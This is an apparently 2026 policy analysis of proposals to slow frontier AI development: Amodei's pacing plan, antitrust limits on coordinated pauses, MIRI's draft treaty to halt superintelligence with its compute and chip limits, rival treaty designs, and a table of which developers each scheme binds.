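Embedded evaluators are outsiders, such as METR staff, who work inside a company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun working with such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.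 Embedded evaluators could see whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, which a yearly auditor under the White House accord might miss. But a company can refuse them unless a government makes them compulsory.

Amodei himself set a limit on democratic coordination. If companies in democracies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would pull ahead. However much they slow, leaders with a three-month lead will have given up three months of progress by the time a rival at full speed catches up.

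Pacing by democracies alone gives a delay about as long as their lead over China, which is a matter of months. Amodei wants a year or two. He also wrote that coordinated pacing needn't make the United States lose its lead, which can't be true if only democracies slow down. The rest of the delay has to come from China's cooperation or from measures that hold China back, and Amodei supports both.

Dividing the world into democracies and authoritarian states also classifies some developers oddly. The United Arab Emirates is a monarchy but an American partner, and OpenAI plans to use G42's data centre campus there. OpenAI would belong to the democratic group even when it trained a model in Abu Dhabi, while MBUZAI, a university that trains open models in the same city, would not.

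### What China might agree to

Amodei thinks the easiest agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users produce them. An agreement that both countries must test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to reach. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

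He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved deterrence. The comparison is weaker on verification, because inspectors could count missiles, but the speed at which a company's models improve their successors is visible mainly from inside the company. Each country might therefore have to admit the other's evaluators to its laboratories or find some substitute.

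The three agreements also differ in how many developers they need. A ban on helping people make biological weapons does little unless it covers every capable model, including those with published weights. A speed limit matters only for the few developers that can automate much of their research, and most of those are probably already on the list that the US and Chinese governments would write.

The United States and China have taken one smaller step. In a footnote to his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to establish an incident reporting hotline with China, announced around Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The hotline would not prohibit anything, and each government can report only what its companies have disclosed to it. But one government could use it to tell the other that an emergency is an accident rather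 than an attack, and it is the only part of Amodei's global step that a government has backed.

### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. However, they ordinarily treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal per se, regardless of the companies' justifications. A coordinated pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

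Companies might lose even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, because harm from AI could fall on people who never bought anything from these companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

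Felstead uses coordinated pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, to show that legal risk depends on how a scheme works. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer may therefore have to pause because of a rival's test result. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme.

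| Version | What starts a pause | Antitrust risk | A developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Carries on |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every participant's models, under separate contracts | Lower than for a direct agreement | Carries on |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Carries on |
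| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause after a failed test | Largely gone | Must comply |

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Only a statute both avoids this legal risk, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and binds companies that would rather opt out.

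Amodei's advice in September, that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, is close to a voluntary version of coordinated pausing. Even that drew a lawsuit within about a week, in which four consumers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). According to Felstead, the companies have a defence if each acted alone, because the law punishes agreements and not parallel decisions. The plaintiffs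 will have to show that endorsing a rival's essay amounts to an agreement.

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, and had already questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Felstead doesn't support a general exemption either, but favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. He suggests that the antitrust agencies could issue new guidance explaining when they would judge a pausing arrangement under the rule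 of reason.

### The five principles of November

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He argued that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still normally need Trump's signature.

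The essay outlines five principles, which Parekh (2026) goes through in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
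- Embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside the company, as bank examiners do.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- A qualified agency would pace the frontier by stopping models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security measures.

Parekh thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

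Anthropic already applies its own version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build future ones. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 60 days and does nothing useful during the wait. Its cycle would lengthen to 74 days, and it would produce about a fifth fewer generations a year. If AI shortened the original cycle to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. The rule therefore has little effect at today's speeds and a larger one as self-improvement accelerates. A company that keeps working with its older models during the wait would lose less.

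In an OpenAI essay published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies share limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits only as they prove their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. They name no government enforcer, so the plan, like other company pledges, would cover only the companies that chose to join.

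### Which companies count, and whether laggards may catch up

Amodei's three steps don't list the frontier companies or set a numerical test. The employees who signed in July used the term loosely, since the signatories include people from Thinking Machines, a start-up that isn't among the leading developers. The September endorsements came from the same four companies that the consumers sued. Anthropic's draft federal bill is more precise, but it counts training operations, so it will miss a growing number of strong models as algorithms improve.

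Amodei's preferred way of pacing makes the definition matter less. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he now prefers capability thresholds, partly because they reward a company for making its models safer. The rule would apply to a developer when its model reached the threshold, whether or not anyone had previously called the developer a frontier company. The agency would still need a way to decide whom to test, because an efficient newcomer may have no reason to report that it is close to the threshold.

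Capability thresholds would also let laggards catch up, at least to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 150 on some index. The leader has reached it and must wait until the agency is satisfied with its safeguards. A rival at 140 that gains 15 points a year reaches the threshold eight months later and faces the same requirement. If the leader is still waiting then, it has lost its commercial advantage.

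Limits on computing power would treat the laggard differently. If every company had to halve its research computing, the ranking would probably stay much the same, but the laggard would have to slow down while its models were still below the dangerous level. In fisheries terms, that protects the founders' shares at the newcomer's expense, so Moonshot or Mistral would have little reason to accept it. A capability threshold is easier for a laggard to accept and harder for the leader. Anthropic's support for a threshold therefore carries some weight, although a company that expects to satisfy the agency first would lose the least from it.

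### Objections from several directions

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. On 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their campaign was a bid for capture or an election-season trick.

The companies have partly met that challenge. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait without a law, and OpenAI paused its largest training. Neither step proves the motive, and a company that is ahead might lose little by taking either. Sacks's charge is stronger against the antitrust exemption, because the exemption would let the leading firms agree on how fast to compete. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Start-ups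 could also suffer under the November principles if a capable model needs expensive safeguards before its developer may continue training. But the alternative is to let a small company train an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and rules based on capability would at least not bind ordinary start-ups.

Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but objects to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that bank examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR can impose none.

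Amodei's November principles answer the point about penalties, because an agency that can block a training run has more power than any evaluator. They don't fully answer the point about who chooses, since a chief executive drafted an outline his own company would have to follow. Legislators could rewrite that outline, whereas nobody outside the industry could rewrite the White House accord before the companies signed it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes moving the decision from laboratories and national governments to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but the assembly would need governments to enforce its decisions on a company that ignored them.

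The objection that slowing down helps China is harder to dismiss, because Berkowitz found no comparable change of mind among Chinese developers and Amodei accepts that China's progress limits how much democracies can slow down. He proposes slowing by less than their lead and protecting that lead with export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is true of precautions that take weeks, such as the 14-day wait, but much less true of a year's delay.

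A longer delay needs China's agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could agree to one without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, provided each is confident that the other is also constrained. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten what he calls throttling to get a mutual deal. His first point is a problem for Amodei, who wants to negotiate a speed limit with China while maintaining the chip controls that help keep it in second place.

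Some safety advocates think the whole plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation but calls the standard that Anthropic hopes to set for the industry "woefully inadequate". Anthropic aims to lead the field and draw others towards its safety practices, but he argues that this also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could do so safely.

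That promise leaves the decision with the company, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that forces a pause and makes the most advanced AI illegal. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to make a much more capable model safe. If researchers can learn that from today's models in a year or two, pacing could give them enough time, provided China slows too. If they can't, a rule that lets each company continue once an agency accepts its safeguards would only postpone the danger, and the agency might approve safeguards that fail.

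## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence that is meant to cover everyone

People who doubt that researchers can make superintelligence safe within a year or two want a longer stop than pacing would give. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, published a draft treaty for such a stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world can develop it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would lead, and the aim is for every other country to join.

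The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell how close a given model is to that point, so its rules limit training, chips and research instead. Like *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the text presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector has to show only that a training run was too large, not what the developer intended.

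### The limits on training and chips

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Any run between 10^22 and those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 | No oversight |

Before starting a training run in the monitored band, a developer must give the treaty's technical body access to its code and data and an estimate of the operations the run will use. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse. To train a small model with 5 × 10^23 operations in France, Mistral would need both American and Chinese approval. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above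 10^24 operations.

The chip rule covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same task. Governments must move every such cluster into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely if the chips have to move. By comparison, the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 760 H100s.

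At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster could reach the monitored band but would struggle to reach the ban. Finding the clusters is the weak point. Governments would have 120 days to register all of them, but according to an appendix, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take about two years. MIRI's team concedes elsewhere that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

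### Why the limits are so low, and whom they reach

The draft bans training runs above a threshold that is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. A run at that threshold costs around a million dollars. Training the original GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the draft allows, and training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as many.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the draft's limits on computing operations. The team would rather limit what models can do, but testing them after training may be too late, and nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. A higher limit would be easier to police because larger runs are easier to spot, but the team gave that less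 weight.

The limit was also set low to allow for delay. The team assumed that the treaty would take effect one or two years after publication, while algorithms kept improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 operations after two years is equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 at the start. At the sixfold annual rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it is equivalent to 3.6 × 10^25, more than was used to train GPT-4. A limit that looked extreme in 2025 could therefore permit fairly strong models by late 2027.

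No existing AI law applies at such a small scale. The draft would have banned the Swiss universities' largest Apertus model of 2025, which used about 6 × 10^24 operations, and required Shanghai AI Laboratory to get approval for InternLM3. New York exempts some university research, but the draft bases its exceptions on the type of activity rather than the type of institution. It also has no revenue test that would exempt start-ups. Most hobbyists would be unaffected, because few individuals own 16 H100s and ordinary computing doesn't reach 10^22 operations.

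The draft also covers state programmes. Each government promises to stay within the limits itself and to stop companies from exceeding them. An intelligence agency with a large enough cluster would have to accept some monitoring even if it did no AI work there, though the draft allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues accept that other members might find this unfair. The draft is still much stricter on state programmes than European and American rules, which have military exemptions.

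The limits let people keep using existing models of any size, so a university could download Kimi K3.1 Pro but couldn't train a much weaker model of its own from scratch.

### Research and published weights

A limit on operations alone would not last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters to catch models of the same strength. The limit of 16 chips would have to drop below a single chip within three years, or in about a year and a half at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could monitor everyone's home computer, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

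The draft treaty also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body sorts this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must prohibit. Members may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

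To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They are less confident about monitoring a handful of people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore extending the law on crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

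This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to win support for, and its drafters say they dislike it. U.S. secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data are a precedent. They apply even to ideas that private citizens come up with, but no court has settled whether they are constitutional. The AI rules would cover a much larger field, in which many results are already public.

The draft treaty treats published weights more leniently because nobody can recall them. Anyone may keep running a downloaded model and train it further, but further training needs approval above 10^22 operations and is banned above 10^23. These limits would stop an outsider from using Kimi K3.1 Pro as the base for a much stronger model, at least on monitored chips. They would do little to prevent misuse of the existing model, since removing its safeguards takes far less computing than the approval threshold.

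The draft treaty allows continued use of old models based on an August 2025 judgement that running them didn't obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now harder to defend. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, a treaty signed now would also have to control what existing models work on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than limiting training.

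### What happens to countries that stay out

The draft first sets out the benefits of joining. Only members may own large AI clusters or AI chip factories, and chip sales between members are allowed by default. Members can also keep running AI services under inspection.

Members would by default refuse to send AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Other advanced chips, including those made to a standard the industry reached more than a decade ago, would need authorisation and tracking, which could affect ordinary electronics. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips, unless members decided to end that too.

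Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, needs a special arrangement because other governments might not let it sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar agreement for chips.

If a non-member continues work the treaty would ban, members can impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. They would also share what their intelligence services learn about it, although the draft doesn't require them to spy.

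As a last step, the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its hardware. These measures must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The member must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not annex territory. Other members agree not to retaliate.

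The same rules apply to members that cheat and to those that leave. A member can withdraw on 12 months' notice, but in that time it must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Withdrawal gives a country no quick way back into the race, which removes much of the incentive that Finland's neighbours had to leave the landmine ban. It may also make governments reluctant to join, since they would be agreeing in advance to give up the industry if they withdrew.

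### If only the careful stop

Scher and colleagues warn that if only cautious developers stop, the others will continue towards superintelligence. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They also say that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.

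The first estimate now looks too long, since Raschka puts the best Chinese model about three months behind. The second may also be too long. It is based on how far other countries' own models trail, but a country that stayed out could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and build on it. That country would still lack chips and skilled staff, so holding it back would depend mainly on denying it chips. That comes too late for countries that already have large clusters or, like the United Arab Emirates, are building them.

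The treaty could also fail if a member cheated in secret. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing openly. A member that cheated openly could also move quickly. By their figures, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. A government that expelled inspectors from one large data centre could finish a frontier-size training run before sanctions had any effect, though it would still need the data and methods to make the run useful.

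The treaty's drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would stretch that interval to perhaps a decade, but decided against it because people would lose too much of the benefit of existing AI. With the chips still in place, everyone else must be ready to act within days.

### Whether the threat of force holds up

The draft bases its legal case for force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run isn't an armed attack. Some lawyers accept striking first when an attack is imminent, but destroying a data centre because of what a future model might do goes well beyond that. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor that Israel feared would lead to a bomb. The draft's members promise not to treat such actions as aggression, but their promise can't take away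 the rights of a country that never signed.

Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Those cases show that governments will attack another country's facilities, but not that the law permits it. The safer legal route is a Security Council resolution authorising force. It would need the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France to consent or at least abstain.

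The risk of war depends on the target. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea do, so even threatening to bomb their data centres would be dangerous. Evidence is also likely to be disputed, because a training cluster looks much like any other data centre.

The draft's procedures could make a clash more likely. Its Executive Council, whose only first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. However, any single member may take Protective Actions without asking, and the council reviews them afterwards. If the United States attacked a suspected Chinese cluster, it could veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Each country could fall back on its own inspectors and spies, but a government that is refused an inspection has few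 options between a complaint and an attack.

Scher and colleagues answer that governments facing a threat to everyone's survival would use force anyway, and that written rules make the threat of force clearer and harder to abuse. This is reasonable if the countries concerned share the fear, but the countries that stay outside the treaty are likely to be those that don't. To them, the treaty would look like a threat from two superpowers to bomb any country that builds what those superpowers have given up.

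None of the steps against outsiders works unless the United States and China both take part. If China stayed out, members could deny it chips, but it is building its own chip industry, and the final step against it would be an attack on a nuclear power. If the United States stayed out, the treaty would not cover the country with the strongest models and most of the leading chip designers. If both joined, the rest of the world would find it very hard to get the hardware. The two would also have to stay in agreement for decades, since either can veto any change.

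Scher and colleagues conceded that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, secure hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident hotline that the White House wants with China would be one such step.

### Other answers to who must join

Other designs ask for less, and most of them need fewer members.

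| Proposal | Who has to be in | What it limits | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China first, then everyone | Training, chips and research | No chips, sanctions, then force |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | At least the United States and China | Models that fail an audit | Trade and shared benefits |
| Finke | Assumes NATO states and China | Training compute | Diplomatic pressure |
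| Belfield | Any country that wants advanced chips | Unregulated frontier training | No imports of advanced chips |

The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have government safety institutes audit every model above a compute threshold, and a government would have to pause a model's development only if the institute found an unacceptable risk. The paper leaves the threshold to the institutes, after finding that earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. A conditional pause is easier to accept than a halt, but it relies on the audits. The paper notes that evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe, and a national institute might be slow to fail its own country's best company.

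*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is closer to MIRI's approach and borrows many of its verification methods. It proposes building limits into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. The possible triggers it mentions are much higher than MIRI's, at 10^25 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The cluster trigger is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, compared with MIRI's 16. A treaty with those triggers would cover a few dozen sites and leave universities alone, but it would miss an efficient newcomer like DeepSeek in 2024.

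In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, presented at a workshop in July, Finke (2026) asks how such a treaty should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that weaker outsiders remain. Nobody in this scenario can switch off anyone else's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

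Members could also leave on four months' notice, a third of the notice MIRI asks for. Finke imagines an outsider that has just bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest builders have finished a frontier site in about four months, so a member that gave notice then could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would drop the exit clause.

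A treaty between NATO members and China would cover nearly all of today's leading developers but not the chip supply, because Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the memory, would be outside it. Members would then find it hard to stop an outsider from buying chips, the event that would trigger withdrawals in Finke's scenario.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would certify whether a country regulates frontier training properly. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. Nobody has to decide in advance who is a key actor, because any country that needs the chips has a reason to qualify. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive, so regulators need to watch only five to ten large companies, and acknowledges that the plan is less attractive if algorithms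 improve quickly or companies learn to train across scattered sites. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest compute casts doubt on that assumption. The plan also gives little leverage over a country that makes its own chips.

Negotiators could instead set the limit by breakout time, the time a determined team would need to get from what the treaty permits to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by capping the country's uranium and centrifuges to keep it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, negotiators might aim for two or three years, because estimates are rough and governments need time to respond. They could lower the permitted level of models, the number of chips any one organisation may hold, or both.

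A breakout limit starts from the outsider's position and works back to what members may do. It also accounts for AI that helps to build its successors. A rule that froze everyone just below the dangerous level would leave a cheat with little left to do, and the strongest permitted models would help to do it. But a breakout limit is only as good as the estimate behind it, and experts disagree about how far today's models are from danger, whereas inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium.

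Published models also limit how much restrictions on private models can lengthen the breakout time. Governments could order companies to delete the weights of their strongest private models, which would force most cheats to start from weaker ones, but anyone could still start from the best model already on the internet. If a team could get from Kimi K3.1 Pro to a dangerous system in one year, no limit on members' own models would raise the breakout time to two years. Governments could then lengthen it only by cutting the number of chips.

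## The same developers under every scheme

The table below applies the halt treaty and the five AI schemes already in force to twelve developers. Ten appeared in earlier sections. The other two are Magic, an American start-up that builds models for writing software, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-funded institute.

"Bound" means a scheme places duties on the developer. In the chip column, it means sellers need an American licence to supply the developer with fast processors. "Partly" means a scheme covers only some of the developer's models or applies only its lighter duties. The last column assumes that the United States and China have adopted the treaty and no other country has joined.

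| Developer | White House accord | Seoul commitments | American state laws | EU AI Act | Chip controls | Draft halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound | Not bound | Bound |
| Anthropic | Bound | Bound | Partly: most 2026 models below 10^26 | Bound | Not bound | Bound |
| Google | Bound | Bound | Unknown, probably bound | Bound | Not bound | Bound |
| Meta | Bound | Bound | Unknown | Bound, though it refused the Code | Not bound | Bound |
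| SpaceX | Bound | Unknown: xAI signed before SpaceX took over its models | Bound: Grok 4 is above 10^26 | Bound | Not bound | Bound |
| Microsoft | Not bound | Bound | Unknown | Partly; fully if a model passes 10^25 | Not bound | Bound |
| Amazon | Not bound | Bound | Unknown, probably not | Partly; fully if a model passes 10^25 | Not bound | Bound |
| Mistral | Not bound | Bound, but published no framework | Unknown, probably not | Bound | Not bound | Not bound until France joins |
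| Moonshot | Not bound | Not bound | Unknown, probably not | Partly; fully if K3 passed 10^25 | Bound | Bound |
| DeepSeek | Not bound | Not bound | Unknown, probably not | Partly; fully if a model passes 10^25 | Bound | Bound |
| Magic | Not bound | Bound | Unknown, probably not | Unknown: depends on sales in Europe | Not bound | Bound |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Unknown: free research models may not count as commercial | Bound | Bound |

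### Who has the most duties, and who has the fewest

OpenAI has duties under four of the schemes in force, the most of any developer in the table. Anthropic would match it if more of its 2026 models had passed 10^26 operations. Anthropic accepts that California's law covers it, and published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) before the law took effect. Its strongest models may soon be above the 10^26 threshold again. In the LessWrong thread on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

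The number of duties a developer has is a poor guide to its behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as published and substantially implemented. Eight months later the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company an F, a lower grade than Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral, the European company with the most European duties, ranked last of the nine.

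Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle of the table for different reasons. Microsoft has agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate its models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The study lists similar agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not with Amazon. The developer of the best American open-weight model therefore has fewer known commitments than any of its large American rivals.

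Among the schemes in force, only the chip controls fully bind Moonshot and DeepSeek, and those controls contain no safety requirements. Europe's law applies to Moonshot, whose products have reached more than 200 countries and regions, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. Moonshot probably can't use the law's open-source exemption. Under K3's licence, a company that hosts the model commercially and earns more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, as 杨 (2026) notes in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*, and the Commission doesn't treat a licence with such a condition as open-source. Without the exemption, Moonshot would have to document K3 and appoint a European representative even if training the model took fewer than 10^25 operations.

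### What each test misses

The accord binds only the companies that chose to sign it, which leaves out every foreign developer, and also Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the White House lunch but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Seoul list is broader and even includes a start-up, Magic, which joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). But the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page that same month, so the list still uses xAI's old name and omits DeepSeek and Moonshot.

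Eight of the twelve cells for the state laws are unknown because these laws depend on training compute, which developers keep secret and outsiders can estimate only roughly. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which settles SpaceX's cell. For OpenAI, the evidence is Carnegie Endowment (2025), which reports that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that it puts at 6 × 10^25 could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

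Moonshot's revenue is easier to find out. 杨 cites Bloomberg's report that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to over $1 billion in August, with a target of $2 billion by the end of the year. If sales grow steadily towards that target, September to December alone would bring in about $500 million. Moonshot would then meet California's revenue test from January 2027, and only the compute test would keep it outside the law. Alibaba backs Moonshot (Liu 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*), but Alibaba's revenue would count only if it controlled Moonshot.

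DeepSeek's case is nearly the reverse, because it has far more money than sales. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from outside investors and is seeking as much again, and that its founder hoped to spend the money within six months. A law that covered companies spending $1 billion a year on AI research would include DeepSeek, provided an American regulator could check its accounts.

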